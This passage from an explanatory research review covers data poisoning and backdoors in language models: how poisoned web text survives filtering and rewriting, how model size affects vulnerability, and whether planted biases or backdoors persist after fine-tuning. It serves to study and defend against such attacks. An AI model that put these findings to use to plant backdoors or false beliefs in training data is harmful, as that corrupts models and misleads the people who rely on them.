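Poisoned text also has to get through the filters that developers apply to web pages. Graf and colleagues simulated false claims in public comments and estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages would carry such text into the final training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one large training set. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, probably because a plausible false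 sentence looks like any other.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Early evidence on how model size affects vulnerability was contradictory. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one study in which larger models were more vulnerable to attacks on particular tasks but less vulnerable to a general backdoor, and another that found no real difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In *PoisonBench* (2024), vulnerability rose with size in the Qwen-2.5 family and fell in Yi-1.5. *PoisonForge* found that the design of the poisons mattered more than the size of the model.

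Researchers disagree partly because they measure the effect at different stages. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus or Boeing. Right after pretraining, the bias was about equally strong at every size. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models with at least 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. An earlier study cited by the 250-document team found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those backdoors had not been planted during pretraining.

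The measured effect also depends on the test. All three Qwen2.5 models in the capitals experiment favoured the false capital in nearly every direct comparison. In the game, picks of the false capital rose by 14.4 points for the smallest model but only 4.0 and 3.1 points for the larger two. Model size alone doesn't explain this difference, since picks rose by 10.3 points for the much larger Gemma.

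The 250-document study did not test whether its backdoors survive the fine-tuning that developers normally apply before release. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Anthropic cautions that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish.
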